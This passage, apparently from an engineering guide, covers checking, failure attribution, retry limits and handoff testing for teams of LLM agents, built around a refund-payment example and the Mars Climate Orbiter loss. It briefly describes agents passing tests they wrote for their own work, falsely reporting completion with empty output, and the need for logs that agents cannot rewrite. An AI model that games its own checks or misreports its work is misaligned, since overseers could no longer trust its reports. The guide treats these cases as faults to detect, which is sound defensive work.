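The single gate is nearly as reliable as checking after every step but causes more rework. It is cheaper overall if a check costs more than about 61% of what a step costs. A comparison by a program costs almost nothing, so it belongs after every step. A review by a person often costs more than the step it covers, so one review near the end is usually better. This cost comparison somewhat overstates the case for the single gate, because a long result is harder to judge than a short one. The single gate also works only if the shop can repeat all six steps, so it has to come before the payment.

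### The case against gating everything

Every gate adds waiting time. Finance took more than three and a half hours to review the refunds, and six reviews like that would take about 21 hours. During that time, employees make more refunds by hand and the file goes further out of date.

False alarms also accumulate across gates. With a = 0.95, a run in which all six steps are right has only a 74% chance of getting through six gates without a false alarm. False alarms also become a larger share of all alarms as the workers improve. At p = 0.99, this gate raises the share of right work from 99% to 99.8%, but 86% of its rejections are mistaken. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of runs were faulty, only 9% of the reply-only judge's alarms would be real. People who investigate such alarms soon learn to dismiss both the false and the real ones.

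Adding an automatic check can let more mistakes through if it makes human reviewers less careful. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that if work must pass both an existing check and a new one, the new check can't increase false passes, only false alarms. But the proof applies only if the existing check stays the same. Suppose the finance team catches 80% of pricing mistakes when it reads the file closely, but only 30% when it assumes that automatic checks have already dealt with them. If those checks can't detect pricing mistakes but the team relies on them anyway, adding them would raise the share of pricing mistakes that gets through from 20% to 70%.

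The shop can reduce this risk by having the gate report what it did not check. The message "All four automatic stages passed" encourages finance to skim, so the gate could instead report "Amounts recalculated with pricing rules version 12; the rules themselves not checked", which shows the reviewer where to look.

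## What to do when a check fails

When a check fails, the orchestrator might wait ten minutes, ask for another attempt or restart the whole run. The right response depends on the cause, which the contract can initially help identify.

### What a broken contract reveals

Under Meyer's rule, a broken precondition means a fault in the caller and a broken postcondition means a fault in the supplier, so the recovery depends on which one failed. If A's list reaches B with fifteen duplicates, B's precondition fails, and running B again can't help. The orchestrator is the caller because it gave B the list, so it has to get a corrected list from A and find out why its own gate let the duplicates through. If the list is sound but B's amounts are wrong, B's postcondition has failed, and B can try again with the same input.

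Some failures don't fit this rule. The contract itself may be wrong. If the pricing rules contain a mistake, the refunds will be wrong even if every agent meets its contract, so someone has to correct the rules before any retry. An outside service may also be late. In that case no agent has broken its contract, and the orchestrator only has to wait.

The checker may also be faulty. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that an unreadable file looks the same whether it is the worker's output or the gate's own reference data. They distinguish the two with a list, written before the run, of files the worker may not change. If the unreadable file is the worker's, the gate rejects the work and the worker tries again, but if it is the gate's, the run stops because the worker cannot repair it. In their own catalogue, 24 checkers had treated a worker's empty or malformed file as a checker failure.

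Ownership doesn't help when a check runs normally but tests the wrong thing. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge that investigates whether an agent or its programming task was at fault. The best version, which could run code and tests, agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (kappa of 0.833 versus 0.929). Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task.

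One fault can hide another. If A leaves out a customer owed 39 euros and B overpays someone else by 39 euros, the sum still matches the control total. Once B corrects its row, the sum no longer matches, even though the correction was right. The orchestrator therefore has to run every check again after a repair.

A capable agent can also hide another agent's fault. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, deliberately broke a team's rules for accepting evidence, and the team still answered correctly in 43 of 72 cases. In one of those 43 cases, two copies of the same news story had counted as independent reports, but the deciding agent noticed and counted them once.

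### Finding the agent and the step

If the contract doesn't show what caused the failure, someone has to search the record of the run. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, measures how well automated methods do this. In 184 failed runs, experts marked the earliest step that would have led to success if corrected, and the agent that took that step. The best method at the time found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

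Later methods do much better. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace errors back from the final failure, then ask GPT-4o whether correcting each suspected step would have saved the run. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, examine whether each agent correctly used the information it received. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tried newer models with an ordinary prompt. The table shows how often each found the right agent and step:

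| | Shorter runs: agent | Shorter runs: step | Longer runs: agent | Longer runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best model in each column | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

The newer models did about as well without a special method, although Zheng and colleagues seem to have tested only 28 longer runs, judging by the percentages (39.3% would be 11 correct answers). Even the best-performing setups missed the step in almost half of the shorter runs and most of the longer ones.

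Planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. In runs of one agent system, Magentic-One, Guo and colleagues located 80.9% of the errors that researchers had planted but only 31.0% of those that arose naturally. The planted errors come from a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, which replays the start of a successful run exactly and then inserts a failure. Differences in run length may explain part of the gap.

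Another difficulty is that a failure often has more than one decisive step, as *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame a verifier that should have caught an error, because the run could still have recovered until the verifier missed it. If A leaves customers off the list and the gate passes it, they would blame the gate, whereas the experts behind Who&When would probably blame A. The shop needs both answers so that it can correct the list for this run and improve the gate for later ones.

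### Do recorded checks help?

Checks help locate errors in some kinds of work. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) have a model derive constraints from the tools' formats, any written policy and the run so far. For example, if an agent reports 11 available T-shirt options, a check recounts them in the shop system's response. A judge then receives a list of violations with the evidence for each.

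On failed retail conversations, this list raised the share of correctly located steps from 29.9% to 42.7%, and on a mixed set of runs from 51.9% to 61.5%. On cloud incidents and web tasks, it added only 1.5 points. A genuine violation can also mislead the judge. In one run, an orchestrator wrongly treated a PDF as downloaded, but the judge blamed a much later blocked action because a check had flagged it.

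Guo and colleagues gained 2.4 to 3.4 points by checking how agents used information at handoffs. In both studies, models worked out what to check only after a run had failed. Contracts written before the run might help more because they would state what each agent had promised, but neither study tested this.

Keeping fuller records seems to matter more. Chen and colleagues located the decisive step in 17% of 220 failures when they had little more than the agents' outputs, and in 30% when they also had the inputs and the system's configuration. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised this to 33%. In Han's experiment, a model identified 26% of the broken rules from public outputs and 63% from internal records.

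Han also warns against treating a missing record as proof that something didn't happen. If the log has no approval lookup, C may have skipped it or the log may be incomplete. Han therefore classes a possible violation as "supported", "ruled out" or "unknown".

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping people involved in finding the cause of a failure. This is still good advice, though a model can suggest where they should look first. The agents' own opinions can also help. In *POIROT* (2026), agents voted privately on which of them was at fault, and the full procedure beat a single judge in eight of nine settings. When the agents shared their assessments before voting, they converged on one answer and accuracy fell.

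### Choosing a response

The orchestrator should first stop later steps from using the faulty result. It can then choose among eight responses:

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and look again | The deadline has not passed, or the evidence is unclear | The bank has not settled a payment yet |
| Retry with the error shown | The input is sound and a second attempt does no harm | B entered some amounts in euros |
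| Repair the input | A precondition failed | A's list contains duplicates |
| Reassign | The worker lacks the ability or access it needs | B cannot read an old order format |
| Restart from a clean state | Good and bad work are mixed, and nothing irreversible has happened | B's folder holds results from two versions of A's list |
| Replan | Every agent did its part, but the parts don't add up to the result | Some customers pay in Swiss francs, and no step converts the amounts |
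| Undo | Someone can reverse a wrong change | An agent changed a customer's address |
| Escalate to a person | The decision needs authority or judgement, or the retries have run out | The pricing rules don't cover an order |

Orzechowski and colleagues matched the response to the cause of each failure, which rescued more file placements than waiting alone could have. When a stronger model takes over from a weaker one, restarting the task can cost less and succeed more often than continuing the weaker model's work.

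A worker that retries needs to know what was wrong. The gate can report to B which rows failed and why, but it should still withhold the control total.

### Limits on retries

Retries need a limit because each one costs money and gives wrong work another chance to pass the check. A limit on each step is not enough if a later failure can send work back to an earlier step. When B rejects A's list and A produces a new one, B needs fresh attempts to process it, so B's retry count starts again.

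In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj and colleagues solve this with a single limit on the number of times the whole run may send work back. If the steps have m₁, m₂ and so on as their maximum numbers of attempts, and the run allows R repair rounds, then:

```
total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + …)
```

Suppose A, B and the agent that prepares the payment batch have three attempts each, and the run allows two repair rounds. The total can't exceed 3 × 9 = 27 attempts, which the shop can calculate before the run starts.

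Every attempt uses part of the current round's allowance. A repair restores that allowance but uses one of the R rounds, which nothing restores, so the run must eventually stop. If each step had its own repair limit instead, two steps could keep sending work back to each other indefinitely. The program also has to read the number of rounds used from a permanent log, since a counter in memory would return to zero after a crash.

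The proof assumes that every call to a worker or gate ends and that no step is waiting for a person. A second proof shows that a run can report success only if the log contains a passing verdict for every step, whatever the workers claim. Neither proof shows that the verdicts are right or that the run achieves anything. While Bhardwaj and colleagues were preparing the paper, an agent in one of their loops returned empty output every time, so the loop used all its attempts and stopped, as proved.

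A limit on the number of attempts caps total resource use only if each attempt also has a limit. Their system enforces its limits during an attempt and reserves part of the allowance for writing a handoff note. If B had 30 minutes with three reserved, it would have to stop work after 27 minutes and write down what it had done. The gate's running time doesn't count toward the 30 minutes, because an unfinished check gives no verdict.

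The system also stops early when the work no longer changes. In tests with a limit of ten attempts, stalled runs stopped three attempts after the last progress, which saved three to seven attempts. The worker in these tests was a simple program, so the results confirm the controller's arithmetic but don't show how often real agents stall.

### Repeating or reversing a payment

Even one retry can cause a duplicate payment if the first payment went through. The usual safeguard is an idempotency key, an identifier that C attaches to each payment. If the bank receives a second request with the same key, it returns the earlier result and doesn't pay again.

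The key must stay the same when C repeats a request, so a program should build it from the run, the customer and the attempt number, such as `refund-run/20118/1`. If C stops after sending a payment but before recording it, its replacement will produce the same key, so the customer won't receive the money twice. The program may move to attempt 2 only after the bank's records show that attempt 1 has permanently failed.

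This works only if the bank supports such keys and stores them long enough. Otherwise, the program has to look up each payment before repeating it. A key also doesn't protect against refunds that employees make by hand, so C still has to check for those.

Some actions can't be undone, only offset by another action. Software engineers call this offsetting compensation. If the shop has overpaid fifteen customers by 39 euros each, it can't simply take back the 585 euros, but it can ask for the money, add it to future bills with the customers' consent, or accept the loss. C's permission to pay doesn't cover any of these choices, so a person should make them.

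Compensation can fail like any other task, so it needs its own contract and check. If several steps need compensation, agents usually compensate for them in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Some effects have no compensation, such as a customer having read another customer's private data. The contract should therefore name the compensation before the action takes place. If there is none, the action should come as late in the plan as possible, behind the strictest gate.

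### Twelve rejected payments

By C's noon deadline, the bank has settled 1,225 of the 1,237 payments and rejected 12, so the verdict is "violated". The orchestrator blocks further payments to those 12 customers.

The bank gives a reason for each rejection. Nine accounts are closed, and three payments failed because of a temporary fault at the customers' bank. C sent the right amounts to the accounts in the payment system, so it was not at fault, although its broken postcondition would normally mean that it was. The contract required C to guarantee something it couldn't control and had no precondition about valid account details. The next version should require C to submit each payment correctly and report every rejection.

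The program can retry the three temporary failures. It first confirms that nobody has refunded these customers by hand, then sends the payments again as attempt 2. Payments to the nine closed accounts would fail again. One of these customers phoned that morning and has already received a refund from an employee. Customer service asks the other eight for new account details, and an employee confirms each account, because a wrong number could send the money to a stranger.

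The record of the failure could look like this:

```
Contract      Agent C, version 1
Check         One settled payment per customer by noon
Evidence      Bank records at 12:00, covering all 1,237 payments:
              1,225 settled, 12 rejected
Verdict       Violated. Later payments do not change this.
Cause         9 closed accounts, 3 temporary bank faults
Fault         Contract: no precondition about account details
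Recovery      3 paid on attempt 2, settled at 15:10
              1 refunded by hand at 10:40
              8 open: customer service, review in 14 days
```

According to the line about evidence, the bank's records cover every payment, so nobody has to guess whether a customer is missing. The record should also link to the approved file, everything C received, and each attempt with its key and result. Without C's inputs, an investigator couldn't tell whether C had chosen the wrong account itself or received it from the payment system.

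No agent should be able to rewrite this history. Bhardwaj and colleagues store a fingerprint of each log entry in the next one, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches its fingerprint. The last entry, which often holds the final verdict, has no later entry to protect it, so the shop should copy its fingerprint to a place the agents can't reach. The program also has to remove private data before it writes an entry, because deleting it later would look like tampering.

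## Testing the handoffs before release

C's contract had no rule for closed accounts, and the shop discovered this only when the bank rejected nine payments. A trial run against a stand-in bank would have shown the gap before any customer was waiting for money, provided the stand-in had one closed account and rejected payments to it.

### Why good parts fail together

B and C can each pass their own tests even if B writes euros and C reads cents, because the tester, not B, wrote the file used in C's test. An integration test gives C the file that B wrote.

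In ordinary software, developers fix the interface in advance, and testers can work from it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that the interface between agents is output that one agent generates during the run and another interprets. B's results on lists written by a tester are therefore a weaker guide to how it will handle lists from A. A fixed file format helps, but B's remarks about unusual cases are still free text. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of research on validating agents, concludes that individual agents' scores are not enough to predict how a team will fail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running the whole team in a sandbox for several rounds, because some failures develop over time.

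Scoring only the final answer misses problems too. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged messages between agents. In one set of runs every task succeeded, yet in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted bad evidence. The tasks succeeded because the correct evidence also reached the deciding agent by a second route. If a developer later removed that route to save money, the same mistakes could make tasks fail.

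Successful test runs may also leave some handoffs untested. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) proposes counting which agents, tools and delegation links the tests have used. If B never passes work to its helper D during testing, the tests provide no evidence about that handoff, no matter how many refunds are correct.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 because of a handoff between two programs. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), software on the ground reported thruster firings in pound-seconds, but the navigation software treated the figures as newton-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor. The errors added up over a nine-month flight. The navigators had aimed for a closest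 approach of 226 km above Mars, but later calculations put it at 57 km, and the spacecraft needed at least 80 km to survive.

The interface specification for the Mars Climate Orbiter correctly required newton-seconds, whereas the Ariane 5 documents had omitted the crucial limit. But the orbiter's ground software did not follow the specification, and the investigation board found no sign that anyone had tested that software from end to end. A format check would have accepted the numbers, but a test firing with a known effect would have exposed the error.

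The board also listed eight contributing causes, most of them organisational. For the first four months of the flight, format errors made the thruster file unusable, so the navigators worked from the contractor's emails instead. Within about a week of starting to use the corrected file, they noticed that something was wrong. They tried to resolve the problem by email rather than through the formal reporting procedure, so it remained unresolved.

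The navigators had joined shortly before launch and taken no part in testing the ground software. They assumed the orbiter resembled an earlier spacecraft, and nobody told them about a design decision that led to more frequent thruster firings. The organisation was running three missions at once, with a single navigator and a team lead on this one. The spacecraft calculated its velocity changes in the right units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. The board thought an early comparison of these figures with the ground software's might have revealed the mistake. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbit, but nobody had prepared for one.

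An integration test should therefore cover what happens after a receiver notices something odd. If C reports that an amount looks a hundred times too small, the test should check that the orchestrator stops the payment and that the report reaches a named person.

### Letting the receiver write the test

The navigators depended on the thruster file but had no say in how its developers tested it. In consumer-driven contract testing, the receiver's developers write tests for what they need from the sender, and the sender's developers run those tests before releasing any change.

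Robinson (2006), in *Consumer-Driven Contracts*, explains the idea with a product search service used by two applications. A marketing application needs each product's catalogue number, name, price and manufacturer, and a reseller's website needs all of these except the manufacturer. Neither needs to know whether the product is in stock, which the service looks up in an expensive old system. But both applications check every reply against the full schema, so removing the stock field would break them. If each application checks only the fields it uses and shares those checks with the service's developers, the developers can see that they can safely remove the stock field but not the price.

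Thoughtworks' *Consumer-driven contract testing* (2016) calls the method essential for teams that want to release their services independently. The open-source tool Pact automates it. The receiver's tests run against a stand-in for the sender and record what the receiver expects. Pact then checks the real sender against that record.

The method also keeps agents from writing the tests for their own work. In Srivastava and colleagues' benchmark, 86 of 132 builds scored nearly perfectly on tests written by the model that built them, and those tests had a median of only 7.5 cases.

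For the refund run, C's developers could give B's developers a test with four invented customers, T1 to T4. Each was overcharged by 39 euros on one order, and T2 was also overcharged by 38.95 euros on another. T3 has already received the full refund, and T4 has received 10 euros.

```
def test_c_can_use_refund_file():
    delivery = run_b_and_build_note("four_test_customers")
    rows = read_csv(delivery.refunds)

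    assert len(rows) == 3                        # no duplicates
    assert all(r["currency"] == "EUR" for r in rows)
    assert {r["customer_number"]: r["amount_cents"] for r in rows} == {
        "T1": "3900",
        "T2": "7795",                            # two orders, one row
        "T4": "2900",                            # 10.00 already refunded
    }                                            # T3 must not appear

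    assert delivery.note["forbidden_action"] == "pay"
    assert delivery.note["approval_record"] == "approvals/refund-run"
```

If B wrote 39 for a refund of 39 euros, the file would satisfy the schema but fail this test. The test ignores the order of the rows and any extra columns, because C doesn't depend on them. The last two lines check that the note still contains the blocker.

Ignoring additions can be dangerous, though. If B started marking disputed refunds in a new column called "hold", C would ignore the column and pay the refunds anyway. As a remedy, Robinson mentions flagging an addition so that any receiver that does not understand it must stop. Every blocker should carry such a flag.

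C's developers may also be wrong about what C needs. *Pattern*, a guide on the website Microservices.io, lists this as an unsolved issue and warns that an application can fail in production even when such tests pass. The shop can reduce the risk by giving C the same file and a stand-in bank, then checking that C plans three payments totalling 145.95 euros. It also needs to run the real A, B and C together sometimes. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that an integration test reveals little about the integration if stand-ins replace all the interacting components.

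Robinson recommends the method only where senders and receivers know each other and can agree on conventions, such as inside one company. The method therefore suits the shop, but not a team that includes an agent from an unknown company.

### How many runs are enough

B may pass the test today and fail it tomorrow with the same input, so one pass proves little. The rule of thumb for gates applies here too: after n independent runs without a failure, B's failure rate p is probably below 3/n. The exact upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5%:

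```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,   so   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

The bound depends on the number of failures as well as the number of runs:

| Independent runs | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use the 25.9% figure to criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Showing that a failure rate is very low takes many trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 73.1% chance of showing no failures in 313 trials. Reducing that chance below 5% takes nearly 3,000 trials. For an error as serious as paying a customer twice, it is better to have a program prevent it than to test C 3,000 times.

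The runs must also be independent and resemble real work. Suppose the shop tests B ten times on each of six lists, and whether B fails depends entirely on the list. The 60 runs then contain only six independent results, and the upper bound is 39%, not 4.9%. The shop therefore learns more from testing varied lists than from repeating one list.

If a failure occurs, the shop can't leave it out or keep adding runs until the result looks good. *CORE-RL* (2026) shows that, at 90% confidence, one failure raises the number of runs needed for a 5% bound from 45 to 77. If the developers change B to fix the fault, they have a new version and must start counting again.

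*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for such tests: pass, fail and inconclusive. Suppose the shop accepts a failure rate of up to 5%. Twenty runs without a failure are inconclusive, because the true rate could still be 13.9%. Sixty such runs are a pass. Five failures in 30 runs are a fail, because an agent with a 5% failure rate would fail at least that often less than 2% of the time.

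The program that rejects a file with a missing column does the same thing every time, so one run per kind of faulty file is enough. The shop should repeat tests only for steps where an agent makes a decision.

Some outputs have no single correct answer to compare with. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests checking how the outputs of different runs relate to each other instead, a technique called metamorphic testing. If a tester shuffles A's list, every customer should still get the same refund. If the tester adds a customer who is owed nothing, nobody else's refund should change. These tests work even when nobody has calculated the right refunds, but they miss an error that affects both runs equally, such as a wrong pricing rule.

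### After a change of model, prompt or tool

Any of these changes can invalidate earlier results. Bhardwaj describes an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday because the provider updated the model without notice. Each test record should therefore name the versions of the model, prompt and tools, and the shop should repeat a small set of tests regularly, even if it has changed nothing itself.

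What to repeat depends on the change:

- **A new model for B** can change how B reads A's list as well as what it sends to C, so the shop should repeat the tests on both sides of B and the runs of the whole team.
- **A new prompt for B** requires at least the tests that B's receivers supplied. An instruction to write shorter notes could improve B's own results and remove a detail that C needs.
- **A new version of a tool** can make the stand-ins obsolete. If the payment system starts returning amounts in euros, a stand-in that still returns cents will let every test pass.
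- **A new requirement from C** should go to B as a test first. If C will need a payment reference, B has to supply it before the shop releases the new C.

Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a fall of ten percentage points with 90% probability takes about 100 runs per scenario. That estimate is about right for a fall from 90% to 80% if the shop already knows the old version's rate precisely. If it has to measure both versions, it needs about 214 runs of each. At 100 runs per scenario, 50 scenarios take 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at Bhardwaj's figure of $5 to $15 for a complex run.

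A sequential test can lower the cost by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Bhardwaj's experiments used one and needed 78% fewer runs. The experiments covered only three scenarios, and their 7,605 runs cost $227, about three cents each, so small tests with cheap models are affordable in any case. Bhardwaj also checks contracts against recorded runs, which needs no new model calls. This works well for testing a new rule on old behaviour, but recordings of the old model can't show how a new one will behave.

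### Faults to inject at handoffs

Most test runs go smoothly, so they rarely show how the team responds to a bad handoff. Fault injection creates bad handoffs on purpose. A small program intercepts a message between two agents and changes it before the receiver reads it, without modifying either agent. This tests the team's whole response, whereas the planted faults used earlier to measure a gate tested only the gate.

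| Fault | How to inject it | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Delete the currency column from `refunds.csv` | The gate rejects the file and names the column. B supplies a corrected file, which goes through every check again. |
| Wrong unit | Replace 3900 with 39, and all other amounts likewise | The gate finds that the sum does not match the control total. C does not receive the file. |
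| Stale version | Give C version 1 after finance has approved version 2 | The fingerprint does not match the approval. C refuses the file and asks for version 2. |
| Dropped blocker | Remove "do not pay" from the note | The program that checks the note reports the missing blocker. C looks up the approval record, finds no approval and waits. |
| Empty success report | Have B report "complete" with an empty refund file | The gate rejects the work because every customer is missing. The orchestrator does not count the task as complete. |
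| Late reply | Hold back the bank's confirmation until after the deadline | The orchestrator asks the bank what happened and pays nobody again. When the reply arrives, the program records each payment once. |

Each test should check that the agents recover from a fault as well as detect it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-examined 95 failed runs of agent teams. An agent detected the problem in a third of them, but the response never removed the faulty state. The researchers used AI tools to label the runs, so the exact share is uncertain.

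The shop also needs to do the same runs without a fault, as it does when measuring a gate, and to confirm that each fault took effect. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, 318 of 16,200 planned faults never reached their target because the run ended first. Counting those runs would have distorted the results.

Faults that leave a message readable seem to be the most dangerous. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continues without immediate signs of trouble and then fails. Among failures with complete records, 76.2% were silent when part of the content was missing, 26.3% when the content was wrong, 10.0% when it was out of date, and none when evidence never arrived or missed its deadline. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern with agents' tools. Five agent set-ups passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 47.5% of those in which it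 returned bad data. The shop should therefore run more tests with plausible but wrong files than with crashes.

A harder version of each test also damages the replacement. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, agents in a chain recovered in all 18 runs when only the first delivery was corrupted, but in none when the same fault also affected the second. If C asks for a new file and receives the same stale copy, it should stop and alert a person.

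### What tests of agent teams have shown

Zhou and colleagues provide the largest set of results. They ran 100 tasks, including web tasks, programming and office work, with three open-weight models and three team structures. Among tasks that succeeded without a fault, 96.5% to 97.2% failed when a fault was present and the evidence had only one route to the deciding agent. With a second route, 36.8% to 61.6% failed. In a matched comparison, adding the second route turned 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs into successes, while switching to another of the three models did so for at most 4.5%.

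These failure rates partly reflect how the test was set up. A run could count as failed if the required evidence was missing, even if the answer was right. The second route also helped only when the fault occurred after the two routes split. For example, if A leaves a customer off its list and the list is sent to C twice, both copies will be missing that customer.

Zhou and colleagues also compared two kinds of protection. Resending lost messages and suppressing duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% when messages were lost or duplicated. Checking the evidence and refetching it if anything was missing raised success from 55.6% to 100% when messages were incomplete. Neither protection fixed any of the runs that the other fixed, so a team needs both.

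The ordinary program code around agents also needs more testing. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular agent systems, focusing on code that depends on a model's output, such as the code that reads a reply and calls a tool. On average, the developers' tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code. When the researchers planted small faults in it, the tests caught 33.6%, with a range from 3.6% to 70.9%.

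Xiong and colleagues then built a test generator that uses contracts between the parts of an agent system, covering data formats, preconditions and the order of interactions. Its tests caught 43 of 250 known bugs, compared with 2 for the best general-purpose generator. It also found 122 bugs in current versions, 88 of them previously unknown. This is good evidence that contracts help generate useful tests, although the generator missed 83% of the known bugs.

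Much of the other work still consists of proposals and tools. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) describes how to test a team of agents from its trace. Some contracts apply to single steps and others to the whole trace. After a violation, the tester can replay the run with the stored tool results and the same injected faults. A fault counts as contained only if the system detects it within a set number of steps, takes corrective action, and still produces a final output that meets its contracts. The paper reports no experiments, so nobody knows yet how many real faults this approach would find.

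*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) provides working software that injects faults into agents' messages, model calls and tool calls, and records matching traces with and without the faults, but users have to compare the traces themselves. None of these studies tests consumer-driven contracts between agents, so the case for using them in the refund run comes from experience with ordinary services. *Beyond Component Testing* reports that there is no established way to certify that a team of agents will work together, so the shop can only report which handoffs it tested, with which faults, and how many runs each result is based on.
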